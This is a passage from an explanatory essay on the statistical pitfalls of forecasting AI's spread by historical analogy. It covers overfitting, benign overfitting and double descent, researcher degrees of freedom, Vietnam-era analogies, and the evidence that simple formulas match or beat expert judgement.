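This is where a long list of features does its damage. Take the middle row again and suppose that a single feature separates the two halves. The analyst has forty technologies and doesn't know which feature matters, so adds others to be safe. These turn out to be irrelevant:

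| Features the analyst matches on | Expected matches out of 40 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base rate) | 40 | 0.26 |
| The relevant feature | 20 | 0.17 |
| The relevant feature and two irrelevant ones | 5 | 0.19 |
| The relevant feature and four irrelevant ones | About 1 | 0.32 |

Matching on irrelevant features misleads the analyst indirectly, by excluding cases that would have helped, until the forecast depends on the accidental details of one technology. The analyst would have made a better forecast by ignoring every feature.

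*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the same trade-off for machine learning. Underfitting, the opposite mistake to overfitting, occurs when a model is too simple to capture the relevant patterns.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues give examples from forecasts of American inflation by models trained on data from 1961 to 2019. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic shut down much of the economy. To forecast inflation for the following quarter, the models put very heavy weight on the financial crisis of 2008–09, particularly the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices had also fallen sharply. Some also gave negative weights to the inflation of the 1970s. Inflation turned out to be 4.5%. All the forecasts were too low, and some were as low as −5%. The average of the earlier years, 3.6%, would have missed by less than one percentage point.

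The average also did well in early 2021. Several models spread their weights fairly evenly and forecast inflation of roughly 3.6%, close to the actual 4%. Ridge regression matched the present closely to the 2010s and forecast about 2%.

But the average isn't always the safer choice. When inflation peaked in 2022, most of the models put heavy weight on the 1970s, and the match helped. Energy prices had jumped in both periods, which gave them a plausible common cause. Forecasts can also use similarity without depending on one case. In early 2008 a neural network correctly forecast a mild fall in output by drawing on all the earlier recessions in its data. *LGB+* (2026), which tests another forecasting method, describes an unemployment forecast from the same recession that also drew on every past recession, although it gave the most weight to the latest year.

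### Can't models with thousands of features predict well?

Modern machine learning seems to contradict this. Many neural networks have far more adjustable parameters than training examples and fit those examples perfectly, including their errors. Yet these networks still predict new cases well. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*, or benign interpolation.

Sterkenburg and colleagues illustrate the puzzle with an experiment, published by Chiyuan Zhang and others in 2017, in which networks flexible enough to memorise pure noise could still predict well. Zhang's team replaced the labels on a standard set of images with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and, as expected, did badly on new images. With the correct labels, the same networks did well on new images.

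In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, *double descent*. As a model becomes more flexible, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the trade-off between bias and variance would suggest. The error peaks at about the point where the model can barely fit every known case. With still more flexibility, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

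At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to pass through every data point. It may need extreme coefficients to do so, and a little noise in the data changes its predictions greatly. Beyond the peak, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. In linear models, the usual training method picks the set with the smallest coefficients, known as the *minimum-norm* solution. This can spread the noise over so many features that it hardly affects a new prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains that double descent is mostly a change in variance and is consistent with splitting error into bias and variance. Double descent does not mean that larger models always predict better.

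Stock market forecasting is a more direct challenge, because its data can be almost as scarce as historical cases. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict market returns better than simple ones. In their most striking result, they turned 15 variables into 12,000 features, fitted them to only twelve months of returns, and obtained a successful strategy for timing the market. By the same reasoning, a few past technologies may be enough to support an analogy with seven features.

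Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains the result using the weighted averages described above. When there are more features than observations, a regression forecast is always a similarity-weighted average of past outcomes, here the returns of the last twelve months. Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the months most similar to the present are usually the most recent ones. The 12,000 features therefore amount to a simple rule that gives recent returns more weight, especially when the variables have changed little. This rule happened to work in the historical data.

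Nagel checked whether the model had learned the rule from the data by altering the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The model kept giving positive weights to recent returns, when learning from the new data would have reversed them, and the strategy performed badly. Nagel adds that with a very long record, the same method could search decades for months that resembled the present and average what happened next. That is what people hope an analogy will do, but the method would use many more cases.

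In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12, 60 and 120 months of data. All three showed double descent, with the error falling as they added features beyond the peak. But the historical average still had a lower error than the model without a penalty. They also proved that if none of the features can predict returns, the best ridge penalty is infinitely large, which turns the model into the historical average.

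Their work also shows why the number of features is a poor measure of a forecast's complexity. A model with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty effectively has one adjustable number, the average, while a model with 15 features and no penalty has 16. So a forecast can use thousands of features and still be almost the same as the base rate.

### What a handful of historical cases lacks

Benign overfitting depends on the data. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) summarises theoretical work on when double descent occurs in linear models. The signal has to be strong compared with the noise and lie along the few main directions in which the data vary. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) describes the other requirement, that the noise has to end up in many unimportant directions, where it has little effect on predictions. Its experiments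 show that a small ridge penalty removes the peak in the error.

According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all the research on benign overfitting in neural networks concerns data with far more dimensions than data points. Historical comparisons can meet this condition, because anyone comparing technologies can easily list more features than cases. But nobody has shown that the features people list for AI and electricity contain a strong signal about how fast technologies spread, or that the accidents of each case cancel out.

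A person arguing from one matched case also applies no penalty, so the analogy has many features, like a modern model, but lacks the rule that keeps them from causing overfitting. In the example with a hundred features, the minimum-norm rule gave the motor a weight of only 0.2 because it counts differences as well as matches. The analyst with seven matches gave it a weight of 1.

Another difference is that machine-learning researchers can check whether their overfitting is benign. CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 60,000 labelled pictures, so researchers can set many aside for an out-of-sample test. They need the test because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues argue, no theorem shows that the simplest of the models that fit perfectly will predict well. The preference for simple models is an assumption about the subject matter. It could be right for images and wrong for the spread of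 technologies, and an analyst who has only the electric motor to go on has no other cases left for a test.

Even a larger collection of cases may represent AI poorly. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) finds that complex models typically need many more observations than simple ones. Their performance also drops more when conditions change, because the more features a model uses, the less likely past data are to include a combination like the present one. If AI is new in several respects, a forecaster who matches on those features will find few or no cases to learn from.

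The analyst with forty technologies can still use a penalty and choose its size using the records. For each candidate size, the analyst forecasts each technology from the other thirty-nine, then keeps the size that gives the smallest average error. Guo and colleagues show that in very large samples, this method does as well as knowing the best penalty in advance. With forty cases the choice will be rough. But if the features help little in predicting how fast technologies spread, the penalty will tend to be large and the forecast will stay close to the base rate.

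## How far can the choice of features steer a forecast, and what limits it?

The analyst with forty technologies compared them on a fixed list of features. People who argue from analogy usually write their own list, often with a past case already in mind. With enough features to pick from, they can make almost any past case look like the closest match to AI.

### Twelve cases and thirty features

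Suppose an analyst can compare AI with any of twelve past technologies on thirty yes/no features. To isolate the effect of choice, suppose also that the features are random, so each technology has a 50% chance of matching AI on each one. A typical technology then matches AI on about 15 of the thirty.

The analyst wants to use the telephone as the source case and to find five features that AI shares with the telephone but with none of the other eleven technologies.

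1. The telephone agrees with AI on 15 features, and any five of those make a list on which the two match perfectly. There are (15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,003 such lists.
2. Another technology spoils a list if it also matches AI on all five features. The chance of that is (1/2)^5, or 1/32.
3. The chance that none of the other eleven does so is (31/32)^11, or about 71%.
4. So roughly 2,100 of the 3,003 lists make the telephone the only perfect match.

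The calculation does not use how fast the telephone spread. It applies equally to any of the twelve technologies, so if six of them spread slowly and six spread fast, the analyst has more than 12,000 lists to choose from for either forecast, slow or fast. Even a technology that agreed with AI on only ten features would be the only perfect match on about 180 lists.

Asking for a longer list doesn't help much, because up to eight features it gives the analyst more room:

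| Features on the list | Lists on which the telephone matches AI perfectly | Chance that no other technology does | Lists that make the telephone the only perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 455 | 23% | About 105 |
| 5 | 3,003 | 71% | About 2,100 |
| 7 | 6,435 | 92% | About 5,900 |

Whether five matches out of five should impress a reader depends on what the analyst chose beforehand. If the analyst had named both the telephone and the five features, the chance of a perfect match would be 1/32, or 3%. If the analyst had fixed the features but could pick any of the twelve technologies, the chance of finding at least one perfect match would be 32%. An analyst who fixes the technology and picks the features afterwards is virtually certain to find one.

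Real features differ from coin flips because many go together and some technologies really are more like AI than others. Readers would also find some lists of features ridiculous. These limits reduce the number of lists the analyst could credibly use. But the analyst isn't restricted to thirty features, and can reword any of them until it matches.

### What four small choices do to an experiment

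Psychologists had a similar problem with their experiments. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that chance can produce "significant" results far more often than that when researchers can choose how to analyse their data.

In one experiment, researchers had twenty students listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece, then give their dates of birth. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, the researchers found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The result came from real students and legitimate statistics, even though listening to a song cannot change a person's age.

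The first version left out that there had been 34 students and a third song. The researchers had also asked the students about a dozen other things, including their political orientation and the square root of 100, and had checked the results after every ten or so participants to decide whether to continue. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the difference was no longer significant.

Simmons and colleagues then measured the effect of such choices by simulating experiments in which there was nothing to find. They generated 15,000 sets of random data for each situation and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses gave a significant result:

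| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten participants per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender in one of two ways, or not at all | 11.7% |
| Run three versions of the experiment and drop one, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each of a researcher's choices looks harmless alone, and none offers more than a few options. When a forecaster leaves out an awkward source case, it is much like a researcher dropping one version of an experiment, and choosing a feature is much like choosing an outcome measure. But a forecaster who picks five features from thirty has 142,506 possible lists to choose from.

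In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), the three psychologists recalled that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to dropping measures or participants to get a significant result. Everyone knew this was wrong, but they saw it as a minor offense, like jaywalking. The simulations persuaded the psychologists that it was a serious one, more like robbing a bank.

In about thirty articles that measured reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found that some researchers discarded responses slower than one second, while others discarded only those slower than five. Either limit can be justified, and that ambiguity is enough to let a researcher who hopes for a particular result sincerely conclude that the limit that produces it is the right one.

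### Why one honest list is enough

An analyst could object that this doesn't apply to them, because they thought of the telephone, wrote down the five features that seemed important, and never looked at another list.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, answer this objection for scientists. They distinguish fishing, which is running many tests and reporting the best one, from running a single test that the researcher would have chosen differently if the data had been different. They think most researchers do the second. Those researchers can truthfully deny fishing, but their results are still less surprising than they look.

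Two studies of women's menstrual cycles, published in the same journal in the same year, compared different days. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile period and compared them with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy combined red with pink, but an effect for only one of the colours would also have fit their theory. Durante and colleagues found no overall effect on voting but opposite effects in single and married women, which also fit their theory. Each team saw only one set of data, so its choices could seem like the only sensible ones.

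This is why Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that we need to know which analyses a researcher would have run on different data, as well as how many they ran.

For an analogy, the equivalent question is what the analyst would have written if another case had come to mind. An analyst who starts from the telephone will find "connects people over a network" an obvious feature to list. One who starts from the electric motor might never think of it, and would list "replaces muscle power in factories" or something else that suits motors. Each list would feel like a plain description of AI. Because the analyst never sees the other 2,099 lists, they don't notice that they have made a choice.

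Gelman and Loken consider a good reply to their argument: a paper should report what its authors found, and would of course have been different if they had found something else. A historian could likewise say that studying a case means discovering which of its features matter. That seems right, and it is a good way to get ideas. But if the case determined the list of features, a perfect match on that list is no evidence that it was the right case.

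They also accept that these choices do little harm when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Two used cars of the same make, age and condition will sell for similar prices whichever details the seller mentions first. The speed at which a technology spreads is much noisier than the price of a used car, and there are far fewer technologies than cars.

### Many teams, one dataset

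In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of analysts' free choices by giving 29 teams the same data. They asked the teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league.

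Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the scans the same way, and they disagreed substantially about several of the hypotheses. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams examine whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of the spread, so bias probably wasn't the main cause.

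These studies may exaggerate the problem. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the red-card data and found much less disagreement when the question was precise. They argued that the original question was vague, so the teams had answered several different ones. This is mildly encouraging for forecasters, who can say exactly what they are predicting, such as the year in which half of all firms will use AI. But the teams all received the same cases and variables. Someone who compares AI with the past has to choose those too, and people can disagree in similar ways about which reference class to use.

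### Past wars and present crises

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether irrelevant similarities can change people's advice. In the first two of three experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

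In the third experiment, 42 political science students advised on an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some read a version with hints of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with hints of the Vietnam War, in which refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during that war. The students who read the Second World War version leaned more towards intervention, although the name of a hall has no bearing on whether intervention would work.

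The size of the effect is uncertain because the samples were small and Gilovich worked thirty years before psychologists began to disclose the choices they made in running and analyzing their studies. The students also had little at stake. We might expect officials who are sending soldiers to war to think harder about their comparisons.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined whether they do in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South in 1965. Khong used declassified documents and interviews with former officials. Three comparisons mattered most, and each came with a list of true similarities:

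| Source case | What it shared with Vietnam | What it seemed to advise |
|---|---|---|
| Munich, 1938 | An aggressor testing the resolve of stronger powers | Resist now, or fight a bigger war later |
| Korea, 1950 | An Asian country divided in two, with a communist north attacking the south | Intervene, but gradually, so that China stays out |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954 | A Western army fighting Vietnamese communists on their own ground | Stay out, or lose as the French did |

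Sceptics suspect that politicians decide first and find an analogy afterwards. Khong replies that officials also used these comparisons in private, and that the Korean analogy helps explain which option they chose. President Johnson's advisers had proposals for much heavier bombing, but gradual escalation fitted the lesson of Korea, where China had entered the war when American forces approached its border.

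The sceptics' view is hard to rule out from documents alone, and it may be right about other cases. Andrew Mumford, a scholar of international relations, argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" politicians have increasingly picked analogies to justify policies they favour on ideological grounds.

Korea could also have supported the opposite advice. An essay on AI metaphors published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes the 1965 debate as one between people who saw another Munich and people who saw another Korea, meaning a quagmire to avoid. Both readings of Korea fit the facts, since the United States did preserve South Korea, but it took three years of costly fighting. So people who agree on the source case can still choose which part of its outcome to carry over.

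The same thing happened with the influenza pandemic of 1918. An article on the History News Network describes how, when Covid-19 arrived, one writer argued that strict lockdowns had worked best in 1918 and another argued that leaving some schools open had been the key.

Analogies also persuade people. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to a foreign crisis. Justifying the response with a historical analogy raised belief that it was the best strategy by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with giving no analogy. Blair and colleagues preregistered the experiments, which makes the result more credible than the mixed findings of earlier studies. Other reasoned justifications worked just as well. The experiments did not require the analogy to be a good one.

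### Naming the features first

The most direct remedy is to write down the features before choosing a source case. Psychologists do something similar when they *preregister* a study, which means publishing their analysis plan before seeing the data. Hundreds of psychologists were doing so by 2018, according to Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018).

In the example with twelve technologies, if the analyst chooses five features before looking for a match, there is a 68% chance that no technology matches AI on all five, a 26% chance that exactly one does, and a 5% chance that two or more do. An analyst who follows this rule will usually have to report that nothing matched perfectly. So if an author presents a perfect match without explaining how they chose the features, the most likely explanation is that they chose the technology first and then picked features to fit it.

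The rule leaves some choices open. When no technology matches on all five features, about two on average will match on four, and the analyst has to choose between them even if one spread slowly and the other fast. The rule is also hard to follow honestly, because anyone who knows enough history to write a sensible list of features already knows roughly which technologies it will favour. A psychologist can avoid this problem by registering a plan before the data exist.

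Naming five irrelevant features in advance does not make them relevant either. The match is then a random draw from the twelve, which gives a worse forecast than the base rate.

### Giving a reason for each feature

A second rule is to explain how each feature affects the outcome. This would remove the utopian books from the comparison between AI and electricity. Hesse and Bartha require something similar of any analogy.

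But reasons are easy to find. Gelman and Loken point out that if the fertile women had worn more white and grey, someone could have argued that bland colours make a pink face stand out. An analyst can also say that costly infrastructure slows a technology because somebody has to build it, or speeds it up because investors who have spent so much need customers quickly. Both reasons are plausible, and a writer who already favours the motor will find the first more convincing.

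The rule is stricter if the reason for using a feature needs evidence from technologies other than the analogy's proposed source. Before citing costly infrastructure as a similarity between AI and motors, the analyst would have to show that it accompanied slow adoption in, say, railways and telephones. Few writers will have records good enough to do this for every feature, so the list of features will probably shrink to two or three.

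### Reporting every defensible list

The analyst could report the forecast under every list that a reasonable person might have chosen, instead of defending one. Steegen and colleagues (2016) introduced this approach as *multiverse analysis*. They applied it to the study of fertility and voting, and found that some of its results depended heavily on choices such as how to classify the women's relationships. Simmons and colleagues had already proposed a smaller version, in which authors who adjust for a variable or exclude some participants must also report the result without the adjustment or exclusion.

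Suppose ten of the thirty features survive a demand for reasons. There are 252 ways to choose five of them. Suppose also that four of the twelve technologies spread slowly and eight spread fast. If the features are still noise, then on average:

| Result | Number of lists |
|---|---|
| The only perfect match spread slowly | 22 |
| The only perfect match spread fast | 44 |
| No perfect match, or more than one | 185 |

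(The numbers don't add up to 252 because of rounding.)

An analyst who wanted a slow forecast could have published any of the 22 lists that support one. Reporting all 252 would show that twice as many support a fast forecast and that most support neither. The technologies themselves split in the same one-to-two ratio. When features are irrelevant, the full multiverse of lists tends to bring the forecast back to the base rate, as a large penalty does in ridge regression.

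A multiverse analysis is more useful for showing that a forecast is fragile than for producing a good one, because someone still has to decide which ten features are defensible and can steer the result by doing so. If the analyst includes "costly infrastructure", "high capital costs" and "few large suppliers" as three separate features, technologies with all three will be the closest match more often. So the share of lists that favour an outcome is not its probability. All 252 lists could even favour the same wrong outcome if none of them includes the feature that matters.

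It is hard to discount an analogy by the number of feature lists its author could have used. Simmons and colleagues considered a similar correction for experiments and rejected it because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given result. The number is even less clear for an analogy, whose author might have been choosing from thirty features or three hundred.

### Testing the list on past cases

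Reasons and disclosure don't show whether a list predicts anything, but the analyst can test this by comparing each of the twelve technologies with its closest match among the other eleven and seeing whether the two spread at similar speeds.

Suppose half of the technologies spread slowly, so that a worthless list is right about half the time. It would have about a 7% chance of being right for nine or more of the twelve. Nine out of twelve is therefore fairly good evidence for a list if the analyst tested only that one. But an analyst who tested all 2,100 lists that favour the telephone could expect about 150 of them to do that well by luck, and could then present the telephone as the winner of an out-of-sample test.

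The analyst must settle on the list of features before the test and use the same list each time. Simmons and colleagues note that an exact repetition of an experiment binds researchers to their earlier choices, while a "conceptual" repetition, which tests the same idea with different measures, lets them choose again. An analyst who explains the motor by infrastructure and the telephone by prices has likewise chosen again, and has tested neither feature.

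Even a fair test is weak with only twelve technologies. A feature list that predicts correctly 70% of the time would get fewer than nine of the twelve right about half the time.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Neustadt and May's lists of likenesses and differences require less information than any of these remedies, and would show when a writer had thought of no differences.

May's minimum of three similarities and three differences is a very weak filter. If a technology agrees with AI on 15 features and differs on 15, there are 455 × 455 = 207,025 ways to list three of each, so all twelve technologies in the example would almost certainly pass.

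The method also has no rule for getting from the two columns to a forecast. In the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson describe how one of them used the method to compare the rivalry between the United States and China with Europe in 1914. He found seven similarities and seven differences, and concluded that war was more likely than he had thought but still unlikely. That may be good judgement, but another historian could draw a different conclusion from the same fourteen entries.

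The choice of features also matters in the manifesto's discussion of the Islamic State. Allison and Ferguson collected fifty earlier groups that were similarly brutal and fanatical, and proposed to narrow them down by deciding which of the Islamic State's characteristics were most salient. The Bolsheviks are a good match if revolutionary politics matters most, but a poor one if the belief that the world will soon end matters more.

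Officials can also ignore a good list of differences. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a long memorandum explaining why Vietnam was not another Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, South Korea had a stable government, and the war there had begun with a conventional invasion across a border. Khong finds that officials kept comparing Vietnam with Korea despite these objections. Ball's favourite comparison, the French defeat, persuaded few of his colleagues.

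Two of Neustadt and May's lesser-known techniques may be more useful for forecasts. As Donato describes them, one is to place bets and give odds on the expected outcome, which replaces "similar to Korea" with a number that can be checked against what happens. The other, called Alexander's question, is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption.

The question is named after Russell Alexander, a public health expert who asked it in 1976, when American officials feared that a new swine flu would repeat the 1918 pandemic. He asked what evidence would make them reconsider vaccinating the whole country at once. The officials didn't pursue the question, and President Ford announced the programme. According to *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*, on the History News Network, the virus never became a killer, and the government stopped the vaccinations after two months, following reports that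 500 people had developed a paralysing nerve disease and more than thirty of them had died.

An analyst who compares AI with the telephone could answer Alexander's question before publishing by stating what share of firms using AI in two years would count against the comparison. Readers could then find out well before the forecast period ends if the telephone was the wrong choice from the twelve, though this test wouldn't show that it was the right one.

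## What did comparisons of expert judgement with simple formulas find?

An analyst with a good list of features still has to turn it into a forecast. Costly infrastructure may suggest that AI will spread slowly, and falling prices that it will spread quickly, so the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each. Most people do this in their heads. For about a century, researchers have been testing how well that works, mostly on predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or how well a student will do.

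### The same facts, combined in two ways

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which asked whether an expert or a formula makes better predictions from the same information. Some psychologists doubted that statistics could tell them anything about an individual. Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill met similar objections in medicine. He answered that if every patient were unique, doctors couldn't learn from experience either, since they choose treatments based on what happened to earlier patients. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts both arguments and places Meehl between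 them, but closer to Hill.

Meehl's comparison requires the expert and the formula to predict the same outcome for the same people from the same information. The outcome must have only a few possible values, such as "reoffends" or "doesn't". Some of the information can come from human judgement, such as an interviewer's rating of how hostile a prisoner seemed, because the comparison tests only how the facts are combined, not how they were collected. The formula also must not gain from overfitting, so researchers usually test it on cases they didn't use to build it.

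Many studies have broken the rule that the expert and the formula should have equal information, usually by giving the expert more. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, point out that this extra information makes the result more impressive when the formula predicts better, but hard to interpret when the expert does. If a doctor who has examined the patient beats a formula that uses only laboratory results, the examination may have revealed something that would have helped the formula just as much.

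In one of the earliest comparisons, in the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men who came before the Illinois parole board, such as their age and whether they had ever held a job, and gave each man a point for every fact in his favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points later committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. When they expected a man to keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for Burgess's points. When they expected him to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the points. Burgess's method did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

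A Pennsylvania study from the late 1970s, which Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe, had a more lopsided result. Interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects and on the risk of further crime, and the parole board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with how the parolees behaved over the next year. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22, which is better but still weak. The interviewers may have looked worse than they were, because the men they thought most dangerous stayed in prison, where those predictions couldn't be tested. But the board released 85% of the prisoners, so this probably doesn't explain much.

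### What 136 studies found

Meehl's book reviewed about twenty studies, and the formulas were more accurate in almost all of them. The most cited later review is by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, who combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour:

| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction notably better | 63 | 46% |
| About equal | 65 | 48% |
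| Clinical judgement notably better | 8 | 6% |

A study counted as "about equal" if the two methods differed only slightly in accuracy. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Other ways of analysing the same studies lowered the share that favoured formulas to as little as 33% and raised the share that favoured clinicians to as much as 16%.

The most common result was roughly a tie, so the popular summary that "formulas beat experts" is too strong. Still, experts did better in only a few studies, and those weren't concentrated among the most experienced clinicians or in one kind of task. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians fared relatively worse when the information included an interview. We might have expected interviews to help experts a great deal, since they give a vivid and detailed picture of a person. One plausible explanation is that interviews supply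 many striking details that have little to do with the outcome, though we can't confirm this from the review.

Later reviews also favoured formulas. Recht reports that in a 2006 analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, statistical methods did better than clinicians in 52% of 48 predictions, about as well in 38% and worse in 10%. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues analysed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Combining the information by formula rather than expert judgement improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well. Yet Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that people who select staff or students seldom use such formulas.

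The results in medicine are less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mostly to where each draws the line for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more people for tests will miss fewer illnesses but alarm more healthy patients, and whether that is better depends on how much harm each mistake does. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) adds that psychologists' comparisons measure the accuracy of predictions, which isn't enough to show that doctors should have to follow guidelines when they choose treatments. Neither point defends weighing facts in one's head, but both are reasons not to judge doctors only by how often they are right.

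### Is the contest rigged?

Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition, because Meehl scored both sides by their average accuracy. Take all the patients with the same recorded facts, and suppose that a share q of them relapse. If we forecast a probability p for each of them, the average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

No forecast based on the recorded facts can reduce the second part. The first part is zero only when p = q, so the best forecast is the base rate among people with the same facts.

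The equation also shows how much inconsistency increases error. Suppose that 70% of these patients relapse, and that a doctor gives half of them a 90% chance of relapse and the other half a 50% chance, depending on the doctor's mood or on which fact the doctor happened to notice. The forecasts are right on average, but the expected error rises from 0.21 to 0.25.

Recht is right that the scoring favours rules, but his proof concerns the best possible rule. It doesn't guarantee that a formula made from a few hundred cases will come close to that rule, or that experts won't come closer. We need the experiments to find out how formulas and experts compare in practice.

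In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with formulas based on their own judgements rather than on patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians had tried to tell from eleven test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each score, then applied those weights mechanically. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. It contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked, and its main advantage was that it used the same weights for every patient.

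An expert might have good reasons to vary the weights, for example when something in the interview makes one candidate's work history more important, but most of the variation is noise. Kuncel and colleagues report that when researchers remove the part of expert judgement that a weighted sum can reproduce, what remains usually predicts little or nothing.

### Why equal weights work

If the advantage lies in consistency, the exact weights may not matter much. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this. A "proper" linear model adds up the features using weights fitted to known outcomes. An "improper" one gets its weights some other way, for example by making them all equal or even by drawing them at random. Dawes first put every feature on a common scale and decided from general knowledge whether it should count for or against the outcome.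 Here are the correlations between prediction and outcome in four of his five tasks:

| Task | Expert or student judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
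| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the human judges in all four comparisons, and better than the fitted weights in three. Even random weights did better than the judges. Some of these numbers rest on little data, such as the 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee, which comes from only 23 students. But the pattern has a mathematical explanation.

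Moderate mistakes in a formula's weights do little harm as long as every feature counts in the right direction. For example, suppose two unrelated features, X and Y, are measured on the same scale. One forecaster thinks Y matters twice as much as X and uses X + 2Y, while another thinks the opposite and uses 2X + Y. Their scores still have a correlation of (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (1² + 2²) = 0.8, so the two will rank most cases similarly.

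Fitted weights can overfit. According to Dawes, they need 15 or 20 past cases per feature before they do better than equal weights. By that standard, an analyst with forty past technologies could fit weights to two or three features, and fitting all seven features in the motor argument would take 105 to 140 technologies. In *Model complexity*, Collins explains the success of equal weights by the trade-off between bias and variance.

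Dawes's scores and a long list of similarities both give every feature the same weight, but the scores count features that point towards an outcome, while the list counts features that match one particular case. This finding therefore does not vindicate the list. In the earlier example with twenty technologies, costly infrastructure went with a slow spread, a rapid fall in price went with a fast one, and fear for jobs made no difference. An equal-weight score for slow spread would add 1 for infrastructure, subtract 1 for falling prices and leave out fear for jobs, giving a total of zero, which favours neither outcome. In the analogy with the motor, all three features match, and all three count in favour of a slow spread.

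Irrelevant features also make an equal-weight score less accurate. If three features each have a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with each other, their sum has a correlation of 0.9 ÷ √3 = 0.52 with the outcome. Adding three irrelevant features lowers this to 0.9 ÷ √6 = 0.37. With nine irrelevant features it is 0.26, lower than the 0.3 from any one of the good features alone.

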